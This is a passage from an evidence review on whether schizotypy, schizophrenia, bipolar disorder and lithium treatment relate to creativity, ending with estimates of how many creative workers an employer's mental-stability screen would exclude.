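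In *Flexible or leaky attention in creative people*, Zabelina, Saporta and Beeman (2015) proposed that people with real creative achievements have "leaky" attention, while people who do well on divergent-thinking tests have selective but flexible attention. The 2025 result contradicts the claim about test performance. The two teams measured attention differently, so it is hard to say which is right on this point, but both accept that creative achievers have leaky attention.

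### Connecting distant ideas

When asked what goes with "table", most people think of "chair" and little else. Others think of "chair" but almost as readily of "mountain" or "multiplication". Lindell (2014), in *On the interrelation between reduced lateralization, schizotypy, and creativity*, describes the first pattern as a steep hierarchy of associations and the second as a flat one. Lindell cites research in which people with more magical beliefs judged unrelated words to be more closely related than other people did. Lindell suggests that these people rely more on the right half of the brain, but calls this explanation speculative and admits that the findings are mixed.

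Wang, Long and colleagues (2018), in *High Schizotypal Individuals Are More Creative?*, tested both people's associations and their control over them. They gave a schizotypy questionnaire to 388 students in Shanghai and invited back 78 from the top and bottom tenths. The high scorers did better at finding alternative uses for objects and at drawing extraterrestrials. They were also quicker to judge whether unusual examples belonged to a category, such as whether feet are vehicles. The researchers took this speed as a sign of broader concepts, but it is weak evidence because they had predicted that high scorers would be slower.

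They also used the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the print while suppressing the urge to read the word. The conflicting word affected the high scorers less than the low scorers, so the high scorers had better deliberate control. Latent inhibition is automatic, whereas suppressing a word takes effort, so a person could have a weak automatic filter and still be good at rejecting bad ideas, as the third step requires.

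Comparing the top and bottom tenths of schizotypy scores makes a weak link look strong. If schizotypy and creativity correlate at 0.14 and both follow a bell curve, the average creativity of the two groups will differ by about half a standard deviation. The comparison also leaves out the 80 per cent of people in between.

### Why a weak filter might help one person and harm another

*The Manic Idea Creator?* lists the traits that are thought to determine, in Carson's shared-vulnerability model, whether a weak filter leads to creativity or illness. The protective traits are high intelligence, good working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind while using them) and cognitive flexibility. The harmful ones are low intelligence, poor working memory and perseveration (getting stuck on one thought).

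For example, a man on a bus overhears two strangers laughing and has the impression they are laughing about him. If he can hold that impression in mind alongside other explanations, he can reject it and perhaps use it in a short story. If he can't, and keeps coming back to it, he may come to believe it.

The Harvard study could not properly test the model's prediction that a weak filter helps clever people most, because all its participants had high IQs. Polner, Simor and Kéri (2018), in *Insomnia and intellect mask the positive link between schizotypal traits and creativity*, cite a later study in which weak latent inhibition, intelligence and a large circle of close contacts each predicted creative achievement independently. This suggests that a weak filter may add something at any level of intelligence. If so, an employer would lose no more by rejecting the cleverest people with weak filters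 than by rejecting less clever people with weak filters.

These studies also test only half of the model, because they measured achievement but not illness. To test the other half, researchers would have to measure filtering and working memory in a large group of teenagers and follow them to see who became ill.

### How an odd answer earns a high score

In one divergent-thinking task, people list edible things that are white. Harvard Magazine's *Ideas Rain In* reports that creative people go beyond potatoes and popcorn to answers such as paper, paste, Eucharist wafers and underwear.

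Chapman, Asquith and Abraham (2025), in *An Examination of Schizotypy, Creativity, and Wellbeing in Young Populations*, used a common way of scoring originality. They calculated the share of participants who gave each answer, averaged these shares across each person's answers, and subtracted the result from 1. They also counted each person's rare answers, which were those that no more than 10 per cent of the sample gave. The table applies this method to two invented people in a group of 100. The number after each answer is how many of the 100 gave it.

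| Person | Answers | Average share | Originality | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | popcorn (60), rice (50), sugar (40) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ben | popcorn (60), Eucharist wafers (4), underwear (2) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 2 |

Ben's answer "wafers" is unusual and fits the question. "Underwear" is his rarest answer and raises his originality score from 0.68 to 0.78, but it doesn't fit the question because it isn't edible. A strict scorer would reject it, while a lenient one would accept it as a joke and give Ben more credit for it than for "wafers".

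Lenient scoring alone could create a link between schizotypy and creativity, because schizotypy questionnaires measure loose, eccentric speech, among other traits. Some sign of this appears with psychoticism, a related trait that combines impulsiveness with disregard for other people. Polner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychoticism correlated with creativity at 0.16 overall, but at 0.50 when researchers used one particular questionnaire and scored creativity by how unique the answers were.

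Judges can reduce the problem by rating each idea for creativity as a whole. Polner and colleagues had three students judge the ideas after reading a detailed definition of creativity, and found no link between divergent thinking and any dimension of schizotypy.

### Positive, negative and disorganised traits

Acar and Sen (2013), in *A Multilevel Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Creativity and Schizotypy*, combined 268 results from 45 articles. The average correlation between schizotypy and creativity was only 0.07, but its direction depended on the type of trait. Positive and impulsive traits correlated with creativity at 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17), and negative and disorganised traits at -0.09 (-0.12 to -0.06). Even the larger correlation means that positive and impulsive traits account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in creativity between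 people.

Baas, Nijstad and colleagues (2016), in *Mad genius revisited*, use two motivational systems to explain why positive and negative schizotypy correlate with creativity in opposite directions. The approach system drives people to explore and pursue rewards, and the avoidance system deals with threats. Baas and colleagues link positive schizotypy and a tendency to hypomania to approach, and negative schizotypy, anxiety and low mood to avoidance. For schizotypy, they relied on earlier meta-analyses. Their new correlations with creativity were 0.224 for bipolar tendencies in healthy people and -0.064 for depressive mood, which fit the theory.

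Both meta-analyses rely heavily on small studies, often of students, and correlations this small could partly reflect how people describe themselves. Fradera (2016), in *Is this why the research on creativity and mental illness is so contradictory?*, notes that the correlation for bipolar tendencies was strongest when people rated their own creativity, and weaker but still significant when only tests were counted. For schizotypy, Acar and Sen found no reliable difference between self-ratings and tests, or between measures of fluency and originality.

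The field of work may matter more than the type of test. According to Polner and colleagues, Acar and Sen's correlation was 0.21 for artistic creativity and 0.06 for general creativity. It was 0.20 in studies of eminent people and 0.06 in studies of others. The two larger figures come from few studies, but they are consistent with Nettle (2006), who studied poets, artists and mathematicians. He linked art and poetry to divergent thinking and schizophrenia, but mathematics to convergent thinking (finding the single right answer) and autism. A firm would probably lose less by screening out positive schizotypy when hiring mathematicians than when hiring poets.

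The evidence on disorganised traits is contradictory. Acar and Sen grouped them with negative traits, so their -0.09 may apply to social withdrawal and say little about scattered thinking. Three smaller sets of results suggest that disorganised traits can help:

- Polner and colleagues tested 182 university students in Budapest. Students with more disorganised traits were better at problems such as finding the word that combines with "age", "mile" and "sand" (the answer is "stone"), once the researchers adjusted for insomnia and verbal memory. They also reported more scientific achievements, once the researchers adjusted for how much they relied on deliberate reasoning.
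- In an earlier study that the same team cites, people built scenes from random shapes. Those with more disorganised traits built more original scenes, while those with more positive traits built more scenes but less original ones.
- Chapman and colleagues tested 76 people aged 16 to 22 in Yorkshire. Those with more disorganised traits thought of more uses for a bucket, a comb and a belt (r = 0.29) and spent more time on creative hobbies (r = 0.33), but their answers were no more original.

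These findings are tentative. With 76 people, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.48. Polner and colleagues compared four dimensions of schizotypy with seven measures of creativity, so we would expect one or two of the 28 combinations to reach significance by chance. Their adjustments also matter, because disorganised people who sleep badly and forget things got no visible benefit from their traits, and an employer would be hiring someone with the poor sleep and forgetfulness as well as the traits.

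Positive schizotypy, by contrast, went with more real-life achievement in the same students, particularly in the arts, but not with better divergent thinking. This fits poorly with the three-step account, because more and stranger ideas should show up on a test of ideas before they show up in a career. Polner and colleagues suggest that they may have hidden the effect by telling everyone to be original. Alternatively, positive schizotypy may draw people to the arts without making them more inventive, as a family history of illness might.

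### What happens in schizophrenia

People diagnosed with schizophrenia do worse on creativity tests. Acar, Chen and Cayirdag (2018) pooled 42 studies and found a correlation of -0.32 between schizophrenia and creativity (-0.42 to -0.23). The deficit was larger in chronic patients than in those at an early or acute stage, and larger in inpatients than in outpatients. NeuRA's *Creativity* (2020), an evidence summary from an Australian research institute, rates this evidence as moderate to low in quality because results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

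Some of those studies used tests that have little to do with creativity, such as naming as many animals as possible, and the patients did especially badly on them. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of creativity in schizophrenia*, published in March 2026, therefore included only tasks in which people create something. The patients still scored 0.79 standard deviations below healthy controls. The older correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.68, so excluding those tests did not make the deficit smaller.

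Across five studies, patients with schizophrenia scored an average of 0.61 standard deviations lower on originality than healthy controls. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would still score higher than a randomly chosen control about one time in three.

Antipsychotic drugs may explain part of the deficit. Patients were taking them in 14 of the 15 studies in the 2026 review, and too few studies reported doses for the researchers to separate the effect of the drugs from that of the illness. Older patients had larger deficits, which could reflect more years of illness or medication. But the attention and memory problems typical of schizophrenia are already present at the first episode, before treatment, so the drugs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

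### Does creativity rise and then fall?

Acar, Chen and Cayirdag took schizotypy's small positive correlation with creativity and schizophrenia's larger negative one as evidence of an inverted U. Carson calls the same idea a "dose-dependent" relationship. The two results are hard to combine into one curve because they come from different people who took different tests, and the patients with schizophrenia were also medicated and often in hospital.

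To show the curve properly, researchers would need to give one test to people across the whole range of liability. If L is liability in standard deviations from the average and C is creativity, the simplest curve with a peak is

C = a + bL - cL²

and the peak is at L = b ÷ 2c. With b = 0.14 and c = 0.05, for instance, creativity peaks at 1.4 standard deviations above average, and about 8 per cent of people lie beyond that point. A significant value for c is not enough, because creativity might level off without falling. The researchers must also show that it declines beyond the peak.

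Ordinary studies are far too small to detect the fall in creativity past the peak. In the example, creativity falls by only 0.06 standard deviations between the peak and a liability of 2.5, and a sample of 200 students would contain about one person above 2.5.

One study in the 2026 review came closer, because it gave the same tasks to 43 patients with schizophrenia, 35 healthy people with high schizotypy and 39 with low schizotypy. But it had no group with intermediate schizotypy, and the patients were about ten years older than the others and all took antipsychotics. If patients do worse than healthy people with high schizotypy, the cause could be age, medication or the illness itself, and creativity might still rise with liability across its whole range among people who stay well.

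The register studies leave the same question open. Healthy relatives of people with schizophrenia had creative jobs more often than either the patients or the general population. This could be an inverted U, with creativity peaking at moderate liability, or liability could always help creativity while illness ends careers. No study described here shows creativity declining among healthy people with the highest liability. An employer who wanted to accept people with moderate liability but reject those with high liability would therefore have no good evidence that high liability is bad for ideas, and would have to justify the rule by the risk of illness.

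Carson's model predicts that two people with equal liability can fare very differently if one has a better working memory, whereas in a simple inverted U the amount of liability alone determines whether someone benefits. An employer who accepted Carson's model would test candidates for both liability and working memory, and reject only those who combined a weak filter with poor control.

The answer may also depend on who is being compared. *The Mad-Genius Paradox* argues that creative people could have better mental health than uncreative people, even if the most creative among them have worse mental health than the less creative. In a hypothetical population, 10 per cent of 900 uncreative people are ill, compared with 5 per cent of 90 moderately creative people and 9 per cent of 10 outstandingly creative people. Creative people as a whole are healthier than uncreative people (5.4 per cent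 are ill), but the outstanding ones are at higher risk than the moderately creative. A firm that copies a single template will look for it among the outstanding ten, so a finding about the average creative person could mislead it.

### Openness to experience

Openness to experience, which includes a taste for novelty, is consistently associated with creativity. Kaufman and Paul report that students with weak latent inhibition also score higher on openness. Perhaps open people are creative, some of them also hold odd beliefs, and schizotypy itself contributes nothing to creativity.

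The correlation between positive schizotypy and creativity is so small that openness could easily explain all of it. If openness correlates at 0.40 with creativity and at 0.35 with positive schizotypy, openness alone will produce a correlation of 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 between schizotypy and creativity, which is what Acar and Sen found. If openness and schizotypy correlate at only 0.20, openness produces a correlation of 0.08, and a link of about 0.07 remains among equally open people. These overlaps are assumptions, but correlations of this size are common between personality traits.

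The most direct evidence favours the rival explanation. *Vulnerability to Psychopathology and Creativity* (2020) reports three studies with 826 people in total. Positive schizotypy and hypomanic tendencies formed one cluster, and people who scored higher on it were more creative. The researchers found that this was because they were more attracted to novelty. Negative schizotypy, anxiety and low mood formed a second cluster, which was unrelated to creativity.

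Polner and colleagues found that positive schizotypy predicted achievement even after they adjusted for intellect, but that adjustment probably did not account for most of the relevant part of openness. Their measure of intellect covered deliberate reasoning rather than curiosity or a taste for novelty. Kaufman (2009), in *Faith in Intuition Is Associated With Decreased Latent Inhibition*, found that weak latent inhibition in high-achieving adolescents was associated with trusting one's feelings and not with a rational style.

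The 2020 studies measured everything at one time, so they cannot show what causes what. A weak filter might make the world seem fuller of interesting things and so make a person more open. Schizotypy would then contribute to creativity through openness. Carson's model already includes a preference for novelty among the shared vulnerabilities, so its defenders could accept the result without giving it up.

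This difference matters for understanding creativity, but an employer who selects directly on openness can mostly ignore it. If schizotypy has no link to creativity among equally open people, the employer can keep open candidates and reject schizotypal ones without losing creativity, whichever trait came first, but will have fewer people to choose from. With a correlation of 0.35 between the two traits, rejecting the most schizotypal tenth of candidates would remove about 24 per cent of the most open tenth. A firm looking for one template could accept that loss if it had a large pool of candidates.

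If weak filtering adds to creativity beyond the effect of openness, the rejected candidates will on average be slightly more creative than equally open candidates who pass. Kaufman and Paul raise a third possibility, that openness is a protective factor that helps people use a weak filter well. The screen would then do the most damage among open people, whom it was meant to keep, because they would benefit most from a weak filter. Testing this would require a study that measures openness, latent inhibition and creative work in the same large group.

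The choice of questionnaire matters in all three cases. Wang, Long and colleagues used one that combines unusual perceptions, social withdrawal and odd speech into a single total. A cut-off on that total would reject candidates whose traits go with slightly more creativity as well as those whose traits go with slightly less. Rejecting people only for negative schizotypal traits would not reduce creativity, according to Acar and Sen's figures, but it would admit people with high positive schizotypy. In a ten-year follow-up that Polner and colleagues cite, those people were more likely to develop psychotic-like symptoms, mood disorders and drug or alcohol problems.

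## Bipolar disorder, hypomania and what treatment does to creative output

Hypomania can raise a person's output without giving them ideas they would not otherwise have had. A painter who sleeps four hours a night, works fast and feels sure of success will finish more canvases than in an ordinary month. An employer could replace this benefit more easily than the loose associations of schizotypy, since many people with no family history of bipolar disorder are energetic and ambitious.

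### Energy, ambition and speed

People prone to mania tend to be ambitious. *Creativity and bipolar disorder* (Johnson, Murray and colleagues, 2012) reviews eight samples of people at risk and one of patients. People in all nine set themselves unusually high goals for fame and wealth, even when their mood was normal. In two laboratory studies, people with bipolar disorder also kept going longer than controls when a rewarded task became harder. This ambition could keep a novelist working through a third draft in any mood, so a treatment that only stabilised mood might leave it intact.

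Speed of association depends more on mood. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) found that fear and anxiety went with lower creativity. Positive mood went with higher creativity, but the correlation was only 0.15, across 63 studies and 5,165 people. The benefit came from active moods such as enthusiasm, and serenity made no difference. Another meta-analysis that Johnson and colleagues cite found that a good mood helped people generate ideas but not pick the best solution. Moderately good moods helped more than mild or intense ones. If that holds outside the laboratory, hypomania should help creativity but full mania should not.

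Tests of people in a manic episode have given mixed results. In one study, manic patients gave more word associations than healthy controls. In another, sixteen people in hospital with mania sorted objects into categories as broad as those of a highly creative group. But in both studies the manic patients made many more errors than the comparison group. A systematic review, *Creativity in bipolar disorder*, found that patients did worst when depressed or in mixed states (mania and depression together), and no better when manic than when well.

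The lives of famous artists give similarly mixed evidence. Robert Schumann composed an average of 12.3 pieces in manic episodes and 2.7 in depressive ones, according to *The Manic Idea Creator?*. That comparison makes mania look especially productive, because a depressed composer may barely work at all. The psychologist Robert Weisberg used the number of available recordings as a rough index of quality and found that the pieces from Schumann's manic periods had no more recordings than the others. Emily Dickinson wrote poems at ten times her usual rate during three years of apparent hypomania, whereas Virginia Woolf was productive only when she was well.

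Parker (2023), in *Impact of mood stabilizers on creativity*, describes a school pupil who had eight weeks to write six essays and finished them in three days while hypomanic and barely sleeping. Her marks were as good as usual or better. Parker, a psychiatrist, thinks her mood raised her output but did not necessarily make her more creative. Most of his patients also reported functioning better during their highs (76 per cent of those with type I and 86 per cent of those with type II), but overconfidence is a symptom of mania, so these reports are weak evidence that they did.

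### Thirty writers in Iowa and 47 in Britain

Much of the modern belief in a link between mood disorder and creative work comes from a study that the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen published in 1987. In *A Journey into Chaos*, she recalls that she taught English at the University of Iowa before studying medicine, and knew many of the writers at its Writers' Workshop. For the study, she interviewed 30 Workshop writers and 30 people of similar age, sex and education who did other work.

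Andreasen expected to find schizophrenia in the writers' families, partly because James Joyce's daughter and Albert Einstein's son had it. She told PBS that she found mood disorders instead. Eighty per cent of the writers had had a mood disorder at some time, compared with 30 per cent of the controls. Johnson and colleagues report that 43 per cent of the writers and 10 per cent of the controls had some form of bipolar disorder, and that type II was more than twice as common as type I among the writers. The writers' parents, siblings and children also had more mood disorder and more creative achievement than the controls' relatives.

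Thirty people is a small sample, but a gap of 80 to 30 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 9.3, 95 per cent confidence interval about 2.8 to 31). Bias is the bigger worry. Skeptic's *The Persistent Myth of the Mad Genius* summarises the psychologist Judith Schlesinger's objections, including that one person who knew the participants did all the interviewing and judging. An interviewer who knows which people are the writers may question them more closely about a strange month twenty years ago. The writers may also remember such a month better if they think it helped their work.

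Andreasen does not seem to have overlooked bipolar disorder among the controls. Three of the 30 had it, or 10 per cent, while Johnson and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of the population has some form of it, including mild ones. But the writers' odds of having it were almost seven times those of the controls, whereas authors in the Swedish registers had only about twice the usual odds. Biased interviewing could explain part of the difference, as could the registers' omission of hypomania that never brings anyone to a hospital.

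The writers with bipolar disorder did most of their writing in the long periods between episodes, which suggests that hypomania was not the main source of their work.

The psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison questioned 47 eminent British writers and artists for a study published in 1989. Most of them (89 per cent) had been through intense and highly productive creative episodes. In describing these episodes, they most often mentioned enthusiasm, energy, self-confidence and quick associations. Far fewer had signs of illness. Johnson and colleagues report that 26 per cent described periods of elated mood and three people (6.5 per cent) had been treated for mania.

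Jamison had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many barristers or engineers would also remember sleeping little and thinking fast during their best weeks. She also relied on participants' own reports of having been treated rather than diagnosing them herself. The psychologist Christa Taylor points out in Aeon's *Is there any evidence linking creativity and mood disorders* that hypomania is hard to define separately from a good spell of creative work, because both involve fluent ideas, high energy and little need for sleep or food. The American diagnostic manual of 1980 even listed increased creative thinking as a symptom of hypomania. Only about 10 per cent of Jamison's participants reported reckless spending, which is typical of hypomania but not of creative work.

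### Creative people with mood disorders, and patients who create

Andreasen and Jamison both studied creative people and looked for mood disorders. Taylor (2017), in *Creativity and Mood Disorder*, analysed studies of this kind separately from those that measured creativity in patients, and found the conflicting results described earlier. Across ten studies, creative people had more mood disorder, a difference that Fradera (2018), in *Here’s what the evidence shows about the links between creativity and depression*, describes as moderate to large. Across 13 studies of patients, there was no significant difference in creativity.

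Interviews with famous writers can show a strong link between creativity and bipolar disorder even if tests of ordinary patients show none. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people without bipolar disorder is a successful writer, and that the disorder multiplies the odds by 6.9, as in the Iowa study. About 7 in 1,000 patients would then be successful writers. A researcher who gives a creativity test to 50 patients would usually have none of these writers in the sample, and the other 993 in every 1,000 patients might be no more inventive than anybody else.

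People with bipolar disorder score only slightly higher than controls on tests of divergent thinking. *Creativity and transition to bipolar disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies that found an advantage of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen patient outscores a randomly chosen control about 53 per cent of the time.

Milder illness may do more for creativity than severe illness. According to Aeon, Taylor found greater creativity among people with cyclothymia, in which moods swing up and down for years without becoming full episodes. Richards and colleagues had found the same in 1988, after interviewing people about their most creative achievements at work and in their spare time. The 16 people with cyclothymia had achieved more than the 17 with type I bipolar disorder, who did no better than healthy controls. Eleven healthy relatives also scored above the patients'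 average. These groups were tiny, and data from the much larger Swedish registers suggested the opposite.

Creative work might also cause mood disorder. Fradera points to the unstable income, constant travel and heavy drinking in some artistic careers. These can't be the whole explanation, because patients' healthy siblings are also more likely than usual to do creative work, which is one of the better-supported findings in the subject. If they were, an employer who screened out people with a high liability to mood disorder would lose no creativity, because successful artists would have started with an ordinary liability and fallen ill later.

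### Ambition, effort and exploration

If drive explains the creative achievements of people with bipolar disorder, bipolar artists should have more of it than other artists. To test this, Tse, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Bipolar disorders and creativity*, recruited 44 people with bipolar disorder and 69 without any mood or psychotic disorder in Hong Kong. All of them spent at least two hours a week (or eight a month) writing or making visual art.

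The participants filled in questionnaires about their creative achievements and their ambitions for fame and wealth, and did two tasks:

- To measure effort, the researchers let them choose between a small sum for doing nothing and a larger one for squeezing a handgrip hard.
- To measure exploration, they showed a series of blue or orange lights, one colour coming up 75 per cent of the time. On each turn a participant could either watch the light and learn, or bet on its colour for points without seeing the result.

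The two groups did not clearly differ on anything related to creativity. Tse and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for ambition was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed. For creative achievement it was 0.45, so the data were only about twice as likely, which is weak evidence that the groups were the same.

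The bipolar group's average achievement was 0.26 standard deviations lower than the controls'. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.64 lower to 0.12 higher, so a large advantage for the bipolar artists is unlikely. They had also had fewer opportunities. Thirteen of the 44 were not employed, compared with three of the 69 controls, and fewer had postgraduate degrees.

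Ambition was the best predictor of achievement in both groups. Among the 90 more ambitious people, those willing to make an effort had achieved more, but only five were unwilling, so this result could easily be chance. The achievement questionnaire also counts prizes, sales and reviews, which people who want fame and money presumably pursue harder. Ambition may therefore have predicted recognition better than it predicted originality.

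Because every participant was already an active artist, the study cannot show whether bipolar disorder, or the ambition that goes with it, makes people more likely to take up art. Someone with bipolar disorder and little drive would probably not have been in the sample. The researchers also excluded anyone whose medication might impair their thinking, and these may have been the patients whose creativity suffered most from treatment.

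Outstandingly creative people could be more common among those with bipolar disorder even if average creativity is the same. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the disorder may widen the range of creativity without raising the average. If the spread were 10 per cent wider and the average the same, people more than three standard deviations above average would be over twice as common. Tse and colleagues cite one study that found a wider spread. In their own sample, the spread of achievement was 7 per cent wider among the bipolar artists, but that difference is far too small to be reliable with 113 people.

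Johnson and colleagues also cite a survey of 13,700 Americans in which the standard error of creativity ratings was larger for the 84 people with type I bipolar disorder than for everyone else. But the standard error of an average grows as a group gets smaller, so with groups of these sizes it would be about 13 times larger for the bipolar group even if ratings varied equally in both.

### What 25 cases can show

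Studies of people who are already ill can't show whether their creativity came before the illness. The German Early-BipoLife project avoided this problem by measuring creativity before anyone developed bipolar disorder. In *Creativity and transition to bipolar disorder*, high-risk people reported more creative achievement but scored no higher on the art scale, a test of whether people prefer complex, asymmetrical drawings to simple ones.

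The difference in achievement was small (30.6 against 25.7 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations) and came mainly from the part of the questionnaire about creative interests. It was not significant for achievements alone (p = 0.07). The researchers also counted mood swings and early signs of hypomania when judging who was at high risk, so some of these young people may have been busier with creative hobbies because their mood was already raised.

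The table divides the 25 people who developed bipolar disorder in the next two years by their risk and art-scale score at the start.

| | Lower art-scale score | Higher art-scale score |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3 of 370 (0.8%) | 5 of 366 (1.4%) |
| High risk | 6 of 167 (3.6%) | 11 of 202 (5.4%) |

The study's most striking figure is an odds ratio of 7.05, comparing people who had high risk and high scores with people who had neither. Nearly all of that difference comes from the risk. Among high-risk people, those with higher art-scale scores had 1.55 times the odds of those with lower scores, with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 4.27. Altogether, 16 of the 25 had higher scores. If creativity made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in seven.

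About 4.6 per cent of high-risk people fell ill, compared with 1.1 per cent of the others, which is enough to show that the risk assessment works. There were too few cases to tell whether creativity adds anything to it. Across the full range of art-scale scores, each standard deviation increase went with about 45 per cent higher odds of becoming ill, but the true figure could be anything from slightly lower odds to more than double. A study would need about 57 cases to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. Two years is also short, because early symptoms can precede the disorder by about seven years. A firm therefore has no good reason to treat a candidate's creativity as a warning sign, though this study can't rule out that it is one.

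### The same mind with and without lithium

Lithium reduces the number and severity of mood episodes. Lithium treatment is also the closest thing to an experiment in stabilizing a creative mind, because researchers can test the same person on and off the drug.

A patient who says that lithium has taken away their creativity might have fewer ideas, just as many ideas but less urge to pursue them, or trouble remembering words. *Lithium side effects and toxicity* adds that patients may wrongly blame the drug, because bipolar disorder itself impairs thinking even between episodes, and because lithium takes away the unusual sharpness of the highs. Patients may also overlook a benefit, because the depressions that lithium prevents are hard to count.

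Schou (1979), in *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness*, asked 24 artists with bipolar disorder how lithium had affected their work. Twelve said they produced more than before, six said they produced the same amount and six said they produced less. Schou thought the effect might depend on how severe the artist's illness was, how sensitive they were to the drug and whether they had habitually used their manic episodes to work.

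All 24 artists had responded well to lithium. The study included no one for whom it had failed, so the answers look better than they would for artists in general. The study also relied on the artists' own judgement and had no comparison group. Even taken at face value, twelve gains against six losses is weak evidence of an average benefit, because a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about one time in four if gains and losses were equally likely.

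Two placebo studies measured ideas more directly. *Effects of lithium carbonate on associative productivity and idiosyncrasy in bipolar outpatients* (Shaw, Mann and colleagues, 1986) tested 22 patients every week while they took lithium, during two weeks on a placebo, and for two weeks after they resumed lithium. Off the drug, the patients wrote down more associations to words, and more unusual ones. Both changes reversed when they went back on it. Practice can't explain the reversal, because it should have made the last scores the highest.

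*Neuropsychologic Effects of Lithium Discontinuation* (Kocsis and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 46 patients who did not know when they were off the drug. Off lithium, they again produced more associations. They also remembered more and tapped their fingers faster, so lithium seems to have slowed them generally as well as reducing their ideas. The effect was larger in patients who were younger, less depressed or had more lithium in their blood. The age difference might matter to an employer, who would probably prefer young templates, but the researchers examined six factors in only 46 people.

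Patients might have produced more associations off lithium because the drug had been suppressing ideas, or because they were becoming slightly hypomanic. The patients had stopped suddenly, and *Outcome after rapid vs gradual discontinuation of lithium treatment in bipolar disorders* (1993) found that relapse in the first year was about four times as likely after a sudden stop as after a gradual one. A trial in healthy students, which Johnson and colleagues cite, also favours the second explanation, because two weeks of lithium did not reduce their associations. But it involved only about 22 young men and could easily have missed a modest effect.

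*Effects of Lithium on Cognitive Performance* (Wingo, Wingo and colleagues, 2009) pooled 12 studies of healthy volunteers and of patients whose mood was normal. People on lithium scored 0.33 standard deviations lower on creativity (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.64) and 0.24 lower on immediate memory for words. Attention, planning and processing speed did not differ significantly. An average person on lithium would score higher on creativity than about 37 per cent of comparable people off it, instead of 50 per cent. The difference in creativity is about as large as the effect of a good mood in the meta-analysis by Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad.

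The evidence is weaker than it looks. Wingo and colleagues give a total of 539 people, but nine of the 12 studies compared participants with themselves and counted most of them twice, so the actual number was about 310. The width of the confidence interval for creativity also suggests that this result is based on only about 80 people on lithium and 80 off it. And counting word associations is very different from measuring finished creative work, such as a novel.

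Lithium may reduce drive too. Parker cites a 1971 report in which creative patients said it acted as a "brake" on their drive and their ability to express themselves. Ambition was the best predictor of achievement in Hong Kong, so reduced drive could lower achievement more than the loss of a few word associations would. But the evidence comes from patients' complaints, and someone used to being hypomanic may experience ordinary motivation as a loss.

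Some of the harm comes from lithium itself rather than from stable mood. Parker ranks lithium as the mood stabiliser most likely to impair thinking, followed by carbamazepine and valproate, and says lamotrigine has little or no effect. In a 20-week randomised trial in type II bipolar disorder, half of those who completed it on lithium had severe side effects such as slow thinking or trouble finding words. But researchers have hardly tested whether other drugs spare creativity. Parker knows of only one relevant study, in which seven patients improved after switching from lithium to valproate.

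### Does a steadier mood cost output?

The placebo studies lasted a few weeks, and Wingo and colleagues included only patients who were well when tested. They therefore measured the drug's drawbacks on an ordinary day and left out both the productive highs that patients give up and the episodes they avoid. *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation* reports that, among Swedish patients who stopped taking lithium, the average time to a first hospital admission was 14 months for people with type I or schizoaffective disorder and 20 months for those with type II or other forms. Someone who stops might have a very good month of work long before being admitted.

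An invented example shows how these effects could add up over a year. Each artist finishes one piece in a month when they are well, two in a hypomanic month, a fifth of a piece in a depressed month and none in a fully manic month.

| | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Months well | 7 | 5 |
| Months hypomanic | 2 | 1 |
| Months depressed | 3 | 5 |
| Months manic | 0 | 1 |
| Pieces in a year, untreated | 11.6 | 8.0 |
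| Pieces in a year on a drug that prevents all episodes but slows work by 10% | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Pieces in a year on a drug that prevents all episodes and has no such effect | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The artist with severe illness produces more on either drug. The artist with mild illness produces slightly less on the first and slightly more on the second, so the loss comes from the side effect, not the steadier mood. An artist with regular hypomania and hardly any depression would produce less on both, but few people have this pattern of illness. The calculations also leave out suicide, which would end an artist's output and which lithium appears to make less likely.

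Lithium treatment probably reduces fluency of ideas somewhat within weeks. Over several years, people with severe or frequent episodes probably produce at least as much as they would have without treatment, and some produce more. People with mild hypomania are the most likely to lose output, but no trial has followed their work for long enough to tell. These studies do not support giving mood stabilisers to healthy people to improve their work, because healthy people have no episodes to prevent.

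Treatment such as lithium changes a person's moods but leaves their skills, most of their habits of thought and their inherited liability in place, whereas a stability screen rejects the whole person. If creativity benefits from the ambition or openness that people with a bipolar liability have even when their mood is normal, treatment could reduce creative output very little while a screen could still exclude a lot of it. A firm worried about mood episodes would have a case for accepting a gifted candidate who has responded well to treatment.

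## How much creative ability a screen for stability would remove

How much creative ability a stability screen removes depends mostly on how strict it is. Rejecting the one person in a hundred who has a particular diagnosis removes almost none, but keeping only the most stable person in a hundred could remove most of the outstandingly creative people, even if creativity is only weakly correlated with liability to mental disorder.

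### Rejecting patients and their relatives

Suppose a disorder affects 1 per cent of people, and patients have 1.35 times the usual odds of doing creative work, as people with bipolar disorder did in the first Swedish register study. The odds of having the disorder are about 0.0101 in general and 0.0101 × 1.35 = 0.0136 among creative workers, so about 1.35 per cent of creative workers have it. Excluding everyone with the diagnosis would remove that 1.35 per cent of creative workers and about 1 per cent of everyone else. If 1,500 of every 100,000 workers had creative jobs before screening, about 1,495 of every 100,000 who passed the screen would have them.

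That loss of five may be too high. The larger Swedish study found an excess of only 8 per cent among bipolar patients, which Scientific American's *The Real Link Between Creativity and Mental Illness* calls a small effect. With that excess, the loss would be about one worker in 1,500. A rule against schizophrenia would slightly raise the number of creative workers, because patients are less likely than other people to hold creative jobs. A rule against bipolar disorder would most affect literary authors, whose odds ratio for the disorder is 2.21, but it would remove only about 2 per cent of them.

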